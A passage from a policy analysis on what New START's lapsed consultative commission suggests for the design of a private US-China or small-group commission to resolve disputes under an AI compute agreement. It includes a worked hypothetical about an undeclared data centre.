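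Russia also lost the chance to press its complaint about the B-52H bombers and to try the new procedures for the submarine tubes. The United States could not use the BCC to ask about new Russian weapons such as the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. A consultative commission depends on each government having enough to gain from its sessions to keep attending. In 2022 Russia seems to have decided that it could gain more by staying away and using the treaty to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine.

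This broke with earlier practice. Since Brezhnev's time, Moscow had mostly kept strategic arms control separate from its other quarrels with the United States. The American record was imperfect too. The Reagan administration postponed an SCC session in 1981 and wanted to skip one in 1988, and the Deep Cuts paper calls the Biden administration's decision to break off the strategic stability talks in 2022 a mistake. But the stability talks were voluntary, and neither Reagan-era episode ended the SCC's work.

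The Cairo session might have settled the travel problem, since delegates could discuss visas and flights, but it probably would not have brought the inspections back. Ten weeks later the Foreign Ministry was refusing any concession on compliance, and Putin's conditions concerned the war and the British and French arsenals, which no BCC delegation could negotiate.

In June 2023 the United States offered talks without preconditions on nuclear risks and what should follow New START. Russia's presidential spokesman called the offer "important and positive", but Moscow did not take it up. Thomas Wright, a former Biden National Security Council official, later described the treaty's last three years to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, as a "zombie extension".

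### After the treaty expired

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to ...", but his government never formally answered.

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes the treaty's last days, when American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. Putin's spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without any such arrangement, and Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range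 ones New START had left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal.

The limits now depend on a conditional Russian promise. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise. That month Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, said the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it.

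Lewis (2026) reports in *The 700 Club* that in November 2026 Russia was still saying it would stay within the limits if the United States did. He judged that both countries were below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but his totals are the ones they exchanged in September 2022. Satellites can show whether those numbers have changed much, but neither government has had a declared warhead count from the other to check since 2023, and Russia has refused inspections since 2022.

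Lewis proposed that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700. The pledge would need no inspections, only a list from each country of the weapons it counted. It is simple enough to make quickly, but the lists could cause the kind of disputes the BCC used to handle. Lewis noted that the old counting rules are awkward to apply to China's empty silos and H-6N bomber.

The United States and Russia now have no body for handling such arguments. The 1988 agreement on missile launches is separate from New START, but it covers notifications and has no provision for complaints. The Senate's requirement for annual reports on Russian compliance with New START also ended with the treaty, so Congress has lost a regular source of information.

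In August 2026, six months after the treaty ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the matter (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Later that month, Ryabkov said Moscow was still open to talks on strategic stability, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД высказались о продолжении переговоров с США по ДСНВ* (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date, and their declaration did not mention limits on weapons. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Ryabkov said the meeting might bring detailed discussion closer, but he saw no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear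 arms control with the United States, with or without China (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

Either government can still complain in a diplomatic note or at a meeting called for another purpose. The United States and China already do this. During 2026 their officials met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

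## Would private commissions suit an AI agreement?

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024. They have not agreed any limits on how either country develops it, so a commission would have almost no rules to apply yet. Researchers have nevertheless looked to nuclear history for ideas, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Many take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. A private commission depends much more than the agency does on what each government can find out for itself and on whether both want the agreement to last.

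The arms control commissions did their best work under six conditions, and AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear arms control | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Silos, submarine tubes, bombers | Chips and data centres, but not training methods or copies of a model |
| Evidence each side could gather alone | Satellites, radars and other sensors | Satellites can find a large data centre but not see what its computers are doing |
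| State control | Armed forces held the weapons | Private companies hold much of the evidence |
| Rough parity | Unequal totals, but each could devastate the other | The United States says it leads and intends to stay ahead |
| Slow change | Silos took months to dig and radars took years to build | Leading models change within months |
| Leaders who wanted the treaty | True of SALT I, but not of Russia and the INF Treaty by 2007 | Both want to talk, but Trump opposes global rules |

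### What can be seen from outside

The most hopeful comparison with arms control rests on computer chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considered AI development that needs thousands of them. In Hatz's summary of the argument, checking an AI agreement might be no harder than checking a nuclear one if the rules covered hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Advanced chips are easier to track than software because their supply chain is concentrated. Satellites can also photograph the data centres that house many of them, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which examines how the United States and China could check on each other, predicts that verification will be much easier if only the most capable systems matter.

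Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Finding them also does not show what they are for, since the same computers can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Large phased-array radars also had more than one possible use. American analysts could infer the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar from its tilt and the direction it faced, but the outside of a data centre offers fewer clues.

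A computer's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Satellites cannot detect training methods or model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. Under the 1974 procedures, each country left dismantled silos open for six months so that the other could inspect them by satellite. No similar display could prove that a company had deleted every copy of a model's weights.

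The two sides would also lack an agreed way to measure what they were arguing about, so they could examine the same model and still be unable to settle their disagreement. The JCIC settled the dispute over Trident II missiles with a measurement accurate to three centimetres. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. There is no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Research on the inner workings of models cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

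### Evidence in private hands

When the United States noticed that Soviet crews were late in dismantling 41 launchers, Soviet officials could get the facts from their own armed forces, but a government facing a question about AI might have to ask a company. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, describes AI development as "state-centric", while the works Hatz reviewed often treat the dominant role of private industry as a main difference from the early nuclear programmes. The second description fits better, at least for the United States.

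A recent assessment shows how much a company may withhold from publication. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but kept the right to redact the published result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had omitted material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

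AI would pose a serious problem for a commission because an honest answer to a complaint could reveal valuable research methods. In the 1970s the danger lay mostly in the complaint, which could reveal how American intelligence had learned of an activity. American inspectors who looked inside a Soviet missile canister did not learn how to build a better missile, but a Chinese delegation that learned how an American company had sped up its research might be able to do the same. The US government would therefore have good reason to refuse to answer even if the company had broken no rule, and China would have good reason to be suspicious of the refusal.

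Full access might not settle disputes either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. If an evaluator invited by the company could disagree with it about the threshold, officials from a rival government probably would too.

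### Speed and rivalry

Hatz notes that researchers consistently cite the speed of AI progress as one of its differences from nuclear technology. The SCC took more than three years after the SA-5 complaint to define testing "in an ABM mode", and the JCIC spent at least seven years on Trident II. An AI rule that took that long might describe models that were no longer in use. A commission could meet more often than twice a year, but most of the old delays occurred because governments had not decided their positions.

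The lack of parity may be harder to overcome. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare two attempts to control nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

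American policy gives China grounds for the same suspicion. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Chinese officials could easily see a limit on chips or training as an attempt to keep China behind.

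However, another study in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, modelled technology races and found them particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. Parity might therefore make an agreement easiest to reach when the race is most dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue, but the United States initially issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

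Both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name. China called it an AI dialogue, while the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The difference does little harm in a press release, but it could cause years of argument in a treaty, since "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which would exclude most systems in use.

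In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These aims are close to what the SCC's founders wanted. But the incident channel is for warnings that a government sends about its own country's models, and nothing announced so far gives either side a regular way to question the other's conduct. Public statements also do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

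In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

In the same interview, Bessent first said this agreement covered "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version might let a machine order a small strike. He did not explain in either version what a person must do to be "involved", and no satellite could show whether an officer had studied a target or just pressed a button. The SCC's mandate covered ambiguous situations like this, but the United States and China have no such body. They can raise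 the matter at the leaders' next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December.

### When relations sour

China has often cut off military talks to protest against other American policies, then offered to resume them as a concession (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). It suspended talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The cancelled meetings included those held under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, the closest thing the two armed forces had to a consultative commission. According to the Pentagon, China "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level talks before the two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore contacts.

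Russia used New START's commission in much the same way from 2022, although it had a duty to attend, and China could do the same with an AI commission. This is a realistic risk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But two months later, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations again.

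### The case for a two-party commission

A commission could still suit an AI agreement, and the difficulty of verifying such agreements is an argument for having one. Hatz cites several researchers who conclude that where formal verification is unworkable, the useful lessons from arms control are about norms, transparency, confidence-building measures and networks of experts. A consultative commission is that kind of measure because a government can raise a question there without proof, as the United States did about the new Soviet silos. Two governments will have more such questions if they can see little of each other's AI work.

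Stronger inspection powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no one has ever carried one out. Governments reluctant to accuse another country so publicly might still be willing to raise a question in private.

Regular meetings would have some value even if they settled little. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. Both sides therefore have a reason to attend, but also to say as little as possible.

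### The case against

The old commissions mostly settled complaints when one side could give an explanation that the other could check, or could stop the activity without losing much. A company's best training method may be the most valuable thing it owns, and its government could deny that the company was using it. The Soviet Union kept up its denials over the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, even though American satellites had photographed it. A false denial about software might never be exposed, and a record of private meetings could make an agreement seem to be working better than it was.

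Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz reports that several authors contrast this disagreement with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima, which left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do. Commissioners can clarify an agreement's rules, but they cannot make their leaders share a fear of AI.

This case is persuasive for any agreement to limit training methods or the spread of model weights. It is much weaker for one on chips, large data centres and serious incidents, because each side would have some evidence of its own and a government could often answer a question without disclosing how a model works.

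### Those left outside

A private agreement between two governments would leave every other country exposed to risks it could not examine. If the United States and China privately settled a question about a dangerous model, countries whose banks or power grids the model could attack might never learn that the question had been raised. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, also warn that a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear order.

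The nuclear commissions had this fault too. The United States complained to Russia about the 9M729 missile eight months before it told its NATO allies, some of which were within the missile's range. Still, outsiders could learn something about missiles independently, and Stanford researchers were able to test the charges about the SS-25. Outsiders would find it harder to check a claim about an AI model when a company holds the evidence.

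The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, expects a future multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. One of these is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An international inspectorate would give smaller countries information that a two-party commission would not. But it would need access to the evidence that companies most want to protect, and each new member would be another possible source of leaks.

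Countries that host data centres used by American or Chinese companies have a stronger claim to a seat on the commission than other outsiders. They could insist on full membership, as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did over START I, especially if the agreement required inspecting or closing those data centres.

The American and Chinese publics would also be excluded from a private commission's discussions. In the 1970s Americans had to trust senators who had seen secret papers, but with AI they would have to trust a government that might itself be relying on a company's account. METR at least told its readers that evidence was missing and which of its conclusions depended on it, which the SCC never did in its announcements.

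## Drafting a commission for a US–China or small-group AI agreement

Hardly anyone has drafted a private commission, even for chips, large data centres and serious incidents, where one would be most useful. Researchers have written far more about how to detect a violation than about what two governments should do when one of them suspects one.

### What the existing proposals contain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. The comparison omits dispute resolution and excludes works that mainly discuss institutions, so we cannot infer from it how rare consultative bodies are. Other verification papers add little on these subjects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, puts enforcement outside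 its scope.

Proposals that describe an institution tend to copy a large one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes its strongest precedents from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan by the researcher Belfield for an International AI Agency, also modelled on the atomic agency, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

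*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest thing to a consultative procedure. It is a full draft treaty of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Article XI, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets any party raise concerns about "ambiguous situations or possible non-compliance", which is close to the SCC's mandate. The other government must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, compared with ten days under the Convention.

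If the answer does not satisfy the complaining government, that government can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can have its technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Unlike the SCC, it can also find that a country violated the agreement, require a country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If it orders a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either founding member could apparently block one on its own territory. In a dispute between them, the Council would have little more power than the SCC had.

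Another draft, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), imagines a treaty between China and the NATO countries that limits the computing power used to train a model. A new organisation would specify when it was safe to raise the limit, but Finke does not give it the job of handling complaints. *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under an agreement called Plan A, which relies on declarations, chip counts and audits of data centres. Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the two governments would still have to trust those declarations, the standards of evidence and whatever body resolved their disputes.

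A drafter who wants a small private commission therefore has one procedure to adapt and has to take most of the other rules from past nuclear arms control agreements.

### Members and company experts

The first choice is whom each government sends. At the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An agreement could prevent this mismatch by requiring each delegation to include a diplomat and a technical deputy, as the SCC's delegations paired civilians with generals.

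It is harder to decide what role companies should have. A delegation without their experts may not understand the evidence, and governments will struggle to hire equivalent people. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But a company with a permanent seat would learn about its foreign rivals and have a say in complaints about itself.

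The best compromise is to let each government bring in company experts for a single question, under its own commissioner's authority. The experts could explain their own company's site but would not see evidence about a competitor's. The precedent is Votkinsk, where visiting experts settled the dispute over the X-ray scanner in five days.

### Calling a session

Either government should be able to call a session without the other's consent, and some sessions should take place even when neither has a complaint, so that the commission does not fall out of use as the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission (SVC) did. Technical staff could meet monthly at little expense, though this would take up the time of scarce experts. The commissioners themselves might attend only every three months.

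The drafter has to set a deadline, in days, for answering urgent questions. It should be short enough that the disputed activity is unlikely to finish first, but long enough for officials to consult a company and agree on an answer at home, because officials in a hurry may deny everything. The 36 hours and five days that Scher and colleagues propose are a reasonable compromise if the first answer can be provisional.

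A deadline for holding a commission session that is adequate when an AI agreement begins may become too long as the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding computing power. In its example, a country that starts six months behind secretly resumes development while the leader remains halted. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years, because it would have many more chips by then. New START's 45-day deadline for holding a session would use up about an eighth of the first period and a quarter of the second. These figures depend on untested assumptions about growth and rivalry, but the direction is plausible.

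### What a complaint should contain

A complaint form needs separate sections for questions and accusations, and both should give a place, a date and the rule concerned. Russia was able to claim for years that it did not know which missile the United States meant, and a party accused only of "secret training" could respond the same way.

The form should also require the complaining government to state what would settle the matter, such as a chip count, a power record or a visit. The answering government then knows what to provide and can check whether the request is relevant to the rule, which discourages using complaints to seek secrets. However, a complaining government may ask for too little and then look unreasonable when it asks for more. A right to one follow-up request would reduce that problem.

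### Evidence that protects secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. A company can show that it ran a particular program on its chips, but it is much harder to show that it never ran a forbidden one.

A complaining government can often use a commercial satellite photograph in place of a secret one. The answering government could start with evidence that reveals little about its models:

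- photographs of the building and its power connection;
- electricity records, which show roughly how many chips are running and when;
- a count of the chips, with serial numbers for a random sample;
- a short visit by experts whom both governments have approved.

None of these shows what the chips are computing. Researchers have proposed ways to prove what a chip is computing without revealing the model, such as having chips record their own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither these on-chip meters nor privacy-preserving checks are ready for governments to use. A drafter in 2026 should therefore write rules that can be checked with cruder evidence, such as a duty to declare every large site, and let the commission add better methods later.

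The two sides should also agree on the form of each measurement before a dispute begins, to avoid a delay like the one over Trident II missiles.

### Privacy with a time limit

A time limit on confidentiality could preserve the benefits of private talks without the lasting secrecy that covered the SCC's dismantling rules. The commission could keep a question private while it was open, then publish a short notice 90 days after closing it, with the rule, the type of outcome and any agreed text. If a question stayed open for a year, the commission would disclose only that it existed. Either government could withhold a trade secret or an intelligence source, but the notice would have to mention the omission.

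If a question revealed a model that threatened other countries, they would need a warning immediately rather than after 90 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical staff publish detailed test results if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A two-party commission has no neutral official to make that decision, so each government would need the right to warn others after giving its partner a few hours' notice. But a government could abuse this right to embarrass its rival.

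### Changing the technical thresholds

Most drafts limit the number of operations, or individual calculations, that developers may use to train a model. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and a legislature may take longer than that to approve an amendment.

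The drafter could require ratification for every change, which protects legislatures' control, or let the commissioners change the numerical limits themselves, which is faster. Scher and colleagues would let technical staff revise definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. A sensible compromise is for the treaty to set a range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, and let the commission move the limit within it. Legislatures would approve the range once, and later changes within it would not need a vote, unlike the 1997 agreements on theatre missile defences, which never reached the US Senate.

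When the parties to a two-party commission disagree, the existing limit stays in force. A fixed limit becomes looser in practice as AI methods improve, so deadlock would favour whichever government wanted weaker rules. The treaty could reverse this by lowering the limit by a set amount each year unless both governments agreed to keep it. The schedule would depend on a guess about technical progress, and a wrong guess might ban harmless models, but both governments would then have a reason to correct it.

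Finke considers the opposite problem of when to loosen the rules. One option is to have a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough. Finke warns that governments might see such a council as a constraint on their sovereignty if it disagreed with them. They would more readily accept a council that could recommend a higher limit but not impose one.

### When a government refuses to meet

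When Russia called off the Cairo session in 2022, the United States had a deadline to cite but no agreed next step. An AI treaty could provide several:

1. On the day a deadline passes, the absence counts as a failure to answer the question.
2. Within two days, the matter goes to a named adviser to each leader.
3. After that, the complaining government may announce that it raised a question and that the other side refused to meet.
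4. It may also withhold its own declarations or suspend a matching limit, and must restore them when the other side returns.

These steps would increase the consequences of staying away, though they would not force anyone to attend. They would also let the complaining government respond without ending the agreement.

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. As a last resort, it authorises "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and the parties would promise not to retaliate. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would accept a strike on its own territory because a treaty required it. Using the same procedure for ordinary questions and for these actions would also make governments afraid to answer candidly.

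A country could instead leave the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country must give up its large clusters of chips or make them permanently unusable. A long notice period gives diplomats time, but it also binds the government that has kept the rules.

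### An invented complaint: the undeclared data centre

In an invented case, State A and State B have agreed to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts. Neither may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without the other's consent. State A then finds by satellite an undeclared 150-megawatt site in State B.

State A's analysts first work out how soon the site could break the training limit. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site can power about 107,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ a day and would pass 10²⁶ in about 27 days. Passing a limit of 10²⁷ would take about 270 days.

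These assumptions are somewhat cautious for 2026, because they roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Its theoretical peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision developers commonly use for training, and they would get 4 × 10¹⁴ if they achieved 40 per cent of that. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100. At that rate the site would hold 150,000 chips and pass 10²⁶ operations in 19 days. Newer chips do more work with the same power. If they did twice as much as the analysts assumed, the site would need less than 14 days.

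The site is large enough for State A to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it by other means.

A much lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ operations. The 150-megawatt site could pass that in less than seven hours, long before State B had to acknowledge a complaint. An agreement with such a limit therefore has to prohibit the undeclared site itself, as their draft does by banning large groups of chips outside monitored buildings.

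Two sessions a year would be far too infrequent for the 10²⁶ limit. If State A found the site just after a session, it would wait about six months for the next one, and the site could complete six forbidden training runs in that time. The average wait would be about three months, long enough for three runs. With a limit of 10²⁷, at least one session would take place before the site could reach the limit, though delegates might have only three months left to settle the matter.

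START I's 30-day urgent sessions and New START's 45-day deadline would also be too slow, so State A and State B have agreed on shorter deadlines. The table is based on the worst case, in which training starts the day State A's satellites first detect heat from the site.

| Day | What happens | Most of the 10²⁶ limit the site could have used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State A detects heat from the building | 0% |
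| 3 | State A sends a question with the location, a commercial photograph and a request for a chip count | 11% |
| 5 | State B has acknowledged it, within 36 hours | 19% |
| 8 | State B's answer is due | 30% |
| 11 | A special session opens if State A is not satisfied | 41% |
| 14 | Experts visit the site if both governments agree | 52% |
| 27 | The site could pass the limit | 100% |

State A has only three days to decide whether to complain. Washington sometimes took months in the 1970s, so the agreement can work this quickly only if officials have decided in advance which kinds of site justify a question. State A would also have done better to ask during construction. Even the fastest-built leading data centre took about four months, and a duty to declare sites before the chips arrive would give the commission most of that time.

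**Explained.** On day 8 State B replies that the site is a cryptocurrency mine. Such mines also use a great deal of power and cooling, but their specialised machines cannot train AI models. State A asks to see the machines, and on day 14 two of its experts choose some at random and confirm that they are mining machines. State B has revealed nothing valuable, and the commission records that State A has no further questions unless someone installs AI chips there.

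**Corrected.** State B instead replies that a company leased the building and did not declare it. The company was training a model, and State B has ordered it to stop. State A's satellites show the building cooling. On day 14, State A's experts count the chips and read the electricity records, which are consistent with eight days of use and at most 3 × 10²⁵ operations. State B declares the site. The two governments agree that the company may resume training, but the computation already done will count towards the limit.

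The company might still have copied the partly trained model and continued training it elsewhere, so the agreed record should cover that model wherever the company trains it, not only in the building where State A noticed it.

In the refusal case, State B acknowledges the question but says on day 8 that the site is military and none of State A's business. It does not attend the meeting on day 11. By day 13 the matter has gone to the leaders' advisers without result. On day 14 State A announces the refusal and stops sending its own declarations, promising to resume them if State B answers.

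State A still does not know what is in the building. The chips may be running weather forecasts for the air force, or they may pass the limit on day 27. If State A also gives notice of withdrawal on day 14, a four-month notice period would end around day 134, when the site could have performed about five times the permitted number of operations. If the notice period were 12 months, the site could have passed even a 10²⁷ limit by the end of it. The treaty therefore needs a right to suspend matching obligations quickly. The commission would have given State A a documented refusal within eleven days of receiving its question, but State A's leaders would have to decide how to respond.

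### Rules for three to six members

More members mean more possible disputes, because two countries form one pair, three form three, and six form fifteen. Arms control agreements have often dealt with this by creating neutral staff. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 two-party verification arrangements, the countries inspected each other. Among arrangements with more members, 53 per cent worked this way, and the rest used a treaty body or an outside organisation. A group of six could therefore still rely on mutual inspection, but a small neutral staff to keep records and measure chips would avoid much duplication.

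The main advantage of adding a third member is that the accused country need not have a veto. If one member accuses another, the rest can decide whether to request a visit or publish a refusal. The danger is that one bloc could hold a permanent majority. In a group of the United States, four of its allies and China, China would expect to lose every vote. Requiring both the United States and China to agree would reassure them but would restore the veto. A safer rule is to let the uninvolved members vote on procedure, such as calling a session or asking for records, and let each government judge for itself whether there was a violation.

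Most questions could still stay between the two countries concerned, with the host of the data centre present if it is a third country. The other members would receive the question and the outcome but not the evidence, which would limit leaks. If the members also have to approve a settlement, they need a short deadline. START I gave absent members 30 days to object, which is longer than the site in the example would need to break the limit. A three-day deadline would be enough for an urgent temporary measure, which the members could review at their next meeting.

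Smaller members may be reluctant to accuse a powerful country or one of its allies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have historically not requested challenge inspections of countries backed by a great power. They propose automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern in computing would start an inspection without any country making an accusation. A small commission could use a milder version if its members first agreed to share power records. If the records showed an undeclared load above 10 megawatts, the staff would send the host a standard question. Factories and cryptocurrency mines would cause false alarms, but a routine letter would do little harm.

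A group agreement should also protect each member's satellites from interference by the others. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that provide this protection come from two-party treaties. Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and their draft extends the protection to every member. Without it, a small country with no satellites could lose the monitoring that a larger one does on its behalf.
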